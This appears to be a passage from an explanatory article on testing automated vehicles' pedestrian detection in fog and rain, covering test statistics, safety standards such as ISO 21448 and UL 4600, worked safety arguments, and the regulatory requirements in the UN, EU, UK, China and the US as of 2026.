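A useful score is the share of pedestrians whom the detector has found, and keeps finding, by the time the car is its stopping distance away from them. For a car at 50 km/h in the rain, a pedestrian first detected at 25 metres counts as a miss, although mAP would count the detection as correct in every frame from then on. The test should use the speed the car would choose in that weather. If visibility is 60 metres, 80 km/h is unsafe on a wet road with any camera, and the test should show whether the car slows down.

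Engineers also have to keep whole places and whole storms out of the training data. If they split a drive's frames at random between training and testing, a detector can score well by recognising a street from training. Holding back a town tests the detector on new roads, and holding back a storm tests it in new weather. Holding back the data from one car's sensors would also show whether the detector depends on the quirks of a particular camera.

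The number of storms matters because pedestrians in the same storm are not independent. If the fog is thick enough to hide one, it probably hides others. Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) · r)

Here m is the number of pedestrians per storm, and r measures how similar the results within a storm are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose r is 0.1 and a test set has 1,000 pedestrians. If they come from 20 storms with 50 in each, they give about as much information as 170 independent pedestrians. A measured recall of 80 percent then has a margin of error of 6 percentage points, compared with 2.5 if all 1,000 were independent. If they come from 200 storms with 5 in each, the margin is 3 points. A developer with a fixed labelling budget should therefore label a few pedestrians in each of many storms.

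Each weather condition needs its own test result, with a confidence interval. Suppose a detector finds 900 of 1,000 pedestrians in clear weather and 12 of 20 in fog. Its overall recall is 89 percent, but its recall in fog is only 60 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for fog is about 36 to 81 percent, and would probably be wider if the 20 encounters were not independent. The developer should plan for the lower end of that range until more data narrows it. Sorting the fog results by measured visibility would also help, since a result labeled "fog" might come from light haze.

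Testing more conditions raises the chance of passing one by luck. If a system falls just short in each of twelve combinations of weather and distance, and each test has a 5 percent risk of a false pass, the chance of at least one false pass is about 46 percent. To keep the overall risk at 5 percent, engineers can require stronger evidence for each combination. For a test of n pedestrians without any misses, the upper limit on the miss rate rises from 3/n to about 5.5/n, so showing a miss rate below 1 percent takes about 550 pedestrians per combination instead of 300.

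The test set also needs empty roads, because a detector that reports a pedestrian in every patch of mist would have excellent recall but make the car stop constantly. Engineers should measure needless braking per hour in the same weather, at the confidence threshold the car uses.

Even a well-built test set becomes less reliable with reuse, because each time engineers change the detector in response to the results, they fit it a little more closely to the storms in that set. They can hold back a second set, use it only to approve a release, and replace part of it every winter with storms that nobody on the team has seen.

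## What evidence do standards and regulators ask for before deployment?

A developer who has tested a car in fog still has to justify putting it on the road. Voluntary industry standards describe how to build that justification, and laws determine who, if anyone, has to see it. Both mostly leave it to the developer to propose how well the car must perform in fog.

### What the four main standards cover

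ISO 26262, whose current edition dates from 2018, covers faults in electrical and electronic components. Engineers list the hazards that a fault could cause and rate each one for severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E0 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3). The combined ratings give a level from A to D, with D the strictest. If a driverless car loses its front sensors at speed, someone could die (S3), driving at speed is part of almost every trip (E4), and nobody can take over (C3), so the level is D. The usual target at that level is less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. The developer also has to show that the car detects a failed lidar and responds in time.

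Fog does not make components fail, so it falls under a different standard, ISO 21448 (2022), which covers functions that work as designed but are insufficient. Engineers look for *triggering conditions*, circumstances in which an insufficiency leads to dangerous behaviour. For example, the insufficiency might be a detector that needs at least 30 percent of a pedestrian's normal contrast, and the triggering condition might be fog with 60 metres of visibility. The dangerous behaviour would be driving on at 50 km/h.

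ISO 21448 divides scenarios into known and unknown, and into hazardous and harmless. Developers reduce the risk from known hazards by changing the design or restricting where the car drives. They then search for unknown hazards until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Nobody can count the undiscovered hazards, so this argument always involves judgement.

Mud on a camera lens can involve both standards. The camera's electronics still work, so engineers can treat the mud as a triggering condition under ISO 21448. A failed lens-washer pump is a fault under ISO 26262. A team that analyses the two separately could miss what happens when the pump fails on a muddy road.

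ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which applies to machine learning, treats data much like a component that engineers must specify, check and maintain. For fog, a developer would state which fog densities, places and road users the recordings must cover, check the recordings for gaps and wrong labels, and keep the test data separate. The document does not specify how many foggy images are enough.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the *safety case*, a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It lists many topics, including weather, and requires the developer to address each one or explain why it does not apply. It also calls for independent assessment. It sets no pass mark for performance, so an assessor who confirms that the argument is thorough must still judge whether the car is safe enough.

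### A short safety argument for fog

Suppose a developer wants to run driverless taxis in a town, on wet roads, when visibility is at least 60 metres. The developer claims that a taxi will hit a pedestrian in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters. In fog with 60 metres' visibility, a detector that needs 30 percent of a pedestrian's contrast to remain finds the pedestrian at 24 metres. If a car travelling at 40 km/h starts braking half a second after that, it stops in 21 metres on a wet road, so the developer limits the taxis to 40 km/h.

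The argument then has four steps, with invented test results:

| Step | Evidence | Upper limit on failures | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car knows how far it can see and chooses a safe speed | 300 fog banks on public roads, no errors | 1% | Other fog banks may be patchier |
| The detector finds the pedestrian at least 21 metres away | 6,000 encounters at known visibility, no misses | 0.05% | Children, dark clothes, people half hidden by parked cars |
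| The car stops in time | 6,000 braking runs on a wet track, no failures | 0.05% | Worn tyres, unusually slippery roads |
| A broken sensor makes the car slow down or stop | Failure rates and deliberately caused faults | Calculated separately | Faults that nobody thought of |

The limits come from the 3/n rule. The limits for the first three steps add up to 1.1 percent, which is 11 times the target of 0.1 percent, so the evidence does not support the claim. If every error in the first step could lead to a collision, that step accounts for almost all of the excess.

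The first step, estimating visibility, is the weakest because the others depend on it. Suppose the taxi enters a fog bank where visibility is 40 metres, but its software still estimates 60 metres. The taxi keeps driving at 40 km/h, while its detector's range shrinks to 16 metres. It then hits the pedestrian at about 23 km/h, even though its detector and brakes work as they did in the tests.

This step is difficult to test. A team can stage thousands of encounters at a known visibility in a fog chamber, but the chamber's fairly even fog cannot reproduce the patchy fog of every valley. The developer would need to test the step in 3,000 fog banks without an error to bring the upper limit on its error rate down to 0.1 percent, and that rate alone would use up the whole target.

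Lowering the taxi's speed helps sooner. At 30 km/h the taxi stops in 13 metres, so it can still stop in time when visibility is 40 metres. The software would have to estimate visibility at 60 metres when it was really about 32 before the taxi could no longer stop in time. The developer still needs evidence that such large errors are rare, but they are easier to find and rule out than small ones.

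### What the law requires in December 2026

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules have two versions because countries belong to two different agreements. One version is a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. The other is a global technical regulation that can also suit countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States.

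Neither version is automatically binding in December 2026. Countries have six months from the official notice of 30 July 2026 to object to draft Regulation No. 185 (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), countries under the other agreement are expected to start adopting all or part of the technical regulation, or explain in writing why they cannot.

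The UN Regulation and the Global Technical Regulation (GTR) on automated driving systems both require a safety case. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) notes that they prescribe no fixed test procedures. The manufacturer has to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that the manufacturer must describe the weather and lighting in the operational design domain. A manufacturer that includes fog in that domain has to support the choice with evidence, but the rules do not specify how dense the fog in its tests must be.

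The European Commission's binding rules for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), require the car to recognise rain, snow, fog and light levels, and to anticipate when it will leave its operational design domain. When it reaches the limit of that domain, it must stop in the safest possible place. So a manufacturer that excludes dense fog from the domain must still show that the car recognises the fog and stops.

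A national approval authority, or a technical service acting for it, examines the manufacturer's documents and carries out or witnesses tests. The assessors must know ISO 26262 and the earlier version of ISO 21448. The rules call for tests in different environmental conditions within the domain, and simulation alone is not enough for approval. For untested conditions, the manufacturer has to satisfy the authority that the vehicle is "safely controlled".

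The European Commission also suggests an overall target of no more than one death in 10 million hours of operation. By the 3/n rule, showing on the road that a system meets this target would take 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for 100 cars driving day and night. Approval therefore has to rest mainly on the safety argument and on tests of particular situations.

The EU approves these vehicles under a small-series scheme, which lets manufacturers register at most 1,500 of each type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted that limit only for automated valet parking, where cars drive at no more than 30 km/h.

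The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets out draft safety principles that ministers will use when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, CMS expects the UK's full regulatory system to be in place in the second half of 2027. Permits for automated passenger services started on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026).

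China began a pilot scheme in 2023 under which ministries admit individual models after tests and a safety assessment. In December 2025 it admitted the first two Level 3 models, each for certain roads and speeds. The Chinese representative told a UN working group in January 2026 that China's regulation builds on the UN draft but is more detailed, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). More detail could mean more fixed tests, which would make Chinese approval stricter or just more predictable.

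In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA investigates and can order a recall if it finds a defect. No federal standard covers an automated driving system's perception in bad weather. A 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking, which carmakers do not yet have to meet, includes pedestrian tests in the dark, but its test procedure excludes rain and fog.

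GlobalAutoRegs reports that on 31 July 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on new guidance for automated driving, which may include a chapter on safety cases. The comment period runs for a year. The agency is also looking for rules to remove, and Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes a request for comments on standards that may no longer serve a meaningful safety purpose.

California fills part of the gap by requiring permits. To deploy driverless cars, a manufacturer must tell the state's Department of Motor Vehicles which conditions, such as fog, snow or wet roads, the cars cannot handle reliably. It must also summarise its testing and certify that it considers the cars safe. In 2025 the department proposed requiring a safety case as well. A separate state commission issues permits for carrying passengers. California can also restrict a permit later, as it did when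 it temporarily banned Waymo from motorways.

| Jurisdiction | Must the company show bad-weather performance in advance? | To whom? | With what test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN regulation, not yet in force | Yes, for weather in the operational design domain | A national approval authority | Manufacturer's own tests; the authority can check them |
| EU | Yes, for weather in the operational design domain | A national approval authority | Track and road tests in varied conditions; no set fog density |
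| United Kingdom | Under the planned system, as part of overall safety | The transport minister | No fixed weather test in the draft principles |
| China | As part of the pilot's safety assessment | National ministries | Depends on the model and its permitted conditions |
| US federal law | No | Nobody | None for automated driving |
| California | The company declares its limits and certifies safety | Department of Motor Vehicles | Company's own tests |

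Most of these rules do not cover driver assistance, so they would not apply to Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). In Europe, such systems fall under UN Regulation No. 171, which the EU has added to its approval rules for vehicles produced in unlimited numbers. In the United States, a carmaker can sell these systems without first getting approval for how they perform in glare or fog.

### Euro NCAP's checks for rain, dirt and darkness

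Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, includes bad conditions in its 2026 protocol for crash avoidance. A carmaker first predicts how its car will perform in a grid of standard tests, and Euro NCAP checks a random selection. The protocol then adds *robustness layers*, variations that make the tests more like ordinary driving. They include rain, fog, dirt, ice, sun glare, headlight glare and darkness of 1 lux, which is far darker than most lit streets.

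Many checks on perception rely on field data from public roads, while checks on the car's decisions generally require a track test. One reason, according to Perez, Aparicio and colleagues in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, is that test tracks use artificial cars and pedestrians, which a detector may stop recognising if testers change their appearance. Natural rain and fog are also hard to schedule and repeat.

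Field data covers more varied weather than track tests can, but it may not show whether the car would avoid a crash. Under the protocol, the criterion for rain, fog and dirt is whether the function remains available. If emergency braking stays switched on during 10,000 kilometres of rain and nobody steps in front of the car, the data shows that the function was available but not that the car would have detected a pedestrian. To show that, the carmaker would need to report how far away the system first detected real pedestrians and how the carmaker confirmed they were there.

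Perez and colleagues, who include a Euro NCAP employee, tested some of the layers with one camera and one radar on a saloon car. The camera detected far fewer targets at night and estimated their distance and speed less accurately. None of the layers they tested affected the radar much.

The researchers conclude that carmakers can mostly meet the new requirements by adjusting control software instead of fitting more accurate sensors. Their experiment does not support this for bad weather, because it left out the layers that rely on field data, and the researchers expect those layers to significantly affect perception. The conclusion is doubtful even for darkness, since adjusting the braking software cannot give the camera more light.

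Euro NCAP's ratings can push carmakers to improve because buyers compare the scores, but a car does not need a good rating to go on sale.

### Fixed tests or case-by-case judgement?

Manufacturers can prepare for a fixed test, regulators can repeat it, and buyers can compare the results. The UN's existing rule on automated lane keeping, Regulation No. 157, sets a minimum detection range. A system that operates at up to 60 km/h must be able to detect other road users at least 46 metres ahead. If the environment shortens that range, the system must respond, for example by slowing down.

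Consumer advocates and carmakers both want measurable requirements. In its comments to NHTSA on the draft UN rules, Consumer Reports (2026) wrote that a comparison with a hypothetical human driver is not enough without objective criteria. In a survey it cites, 59 percent of American adults strongly supported a "vision test" for autonomous vehicles, and another 20 percent somewhat supported one. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the industry's main US association, objects that nobody can yet measure the "competent and careful" standard. It prefers performance measures for particular scenarios.

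The industry also objects to absolute rules. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that the draft's requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions" ignores limits that every system has, such as blocked sensors and stopping distance. The criticism of the wording is fair, but a developer can reduce the danger from a blocked sensor by making the car slow down.

Fixed numbers in the rules can also be unrealistic in bad weather. The EU rules give a formula for how a car must respond when another vehicle cuts in, and require it to avoid a collision "independently of environmental conditions". A car closing at 60 km/h must be able to avoid a collision when the gap is 27 metres. The formula is based on braking at 6 metres per second squared. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it would need 39 metres, so it could not meet the requirement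 by braking alone.

A safety case can be adapted to different vehicles and roads. A shuttle that drives at 20 km/h and a lorry on a motorway need very different detection ranges in fog, so a single test would be too strict for the shuttle or too easy for the lorry. The safety case also has to cover situations that the tests don't. A car might pass a test with a dummy at 50 metres of visibility but fail when the fog suddenly thickens.

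The main weakness is that the developer chooses the claims and most of the evidence. EU authorities spot-check the argument and may miss an unrepresentative set of fog recordings. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation warns that testing could be endless if rules do not set a clear threshold for sufficient validation. It also believes outside reviewers may lack the technical capacity to judge complex systems.

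These are good reasons to combine the two approaches, as the EU partly does. Fixed tests can reject a poor detector cheaply, and a safety case can cover what they omit. But the EU rules set no fog density, so two authorities could ask for very different tests of the same car. A minimum test with a dummy at several measured visibilities would reduce that difference, and existing fog chambers could run it at low speeds.

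### Approval beforehand or correction afterwards?

The strongest reason to require approval before deployment is that the public should not have to discover a dangerous weakness. Many perception failures go unnoticed until someone gets hurt, and a fault that appears only in fog may take years to show up in crash reports. NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla crashes in poor visibility, for example, has been open for more than two years.

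Consumer Reports asks that NHTSA or outside experts independently assess manufacturers' safety cases. Otherwise, it argues, a safety case could become a documentation exercise in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its system is safe enough. This risk is greatest for claims about rare weather, because outsiders have little road data to challenge them with.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation defends self-certification as flexible enough for new technology. It argues that detailed rules about a company's internal processes add cost without guaranteeing a minimum level of performance. Delaying deployment can also lead to avoidable deaths if a new system is safer than human drivers. Waymo's record suggests that its cars are safer on the streets and in the weather where they drive. Even a careful authority will miss some hazards that only appear in traffic.

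Fixing problems after deployment works best when failures are visible and the company controls its whole fleet. Waymo, for example, restricted its cars the same day that one of them drove into floodwater. Fixes take much longer when private owners drive the cars and investigators must first establish whether glare blinded a camera. Consumer Reports asks for mileage alongside crash reports, but regulators would need separate mileage figures for fog to judge how safe the cars are in it.

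Problems can still be corrected after approval. The UN rules require monitoring after deployment, and EU law keeps the manufacturer responsible for safety after approval. Limiting the number of vehicles can also reduce the harm from a mistaken approval while the company collects evidence.

Even 1,500 taxis would drive too few miles in fog in a year to establish a crash rate for those conditions, so the authority would still have to rely on staged tests and on measurements of how far away the cars can detect people.
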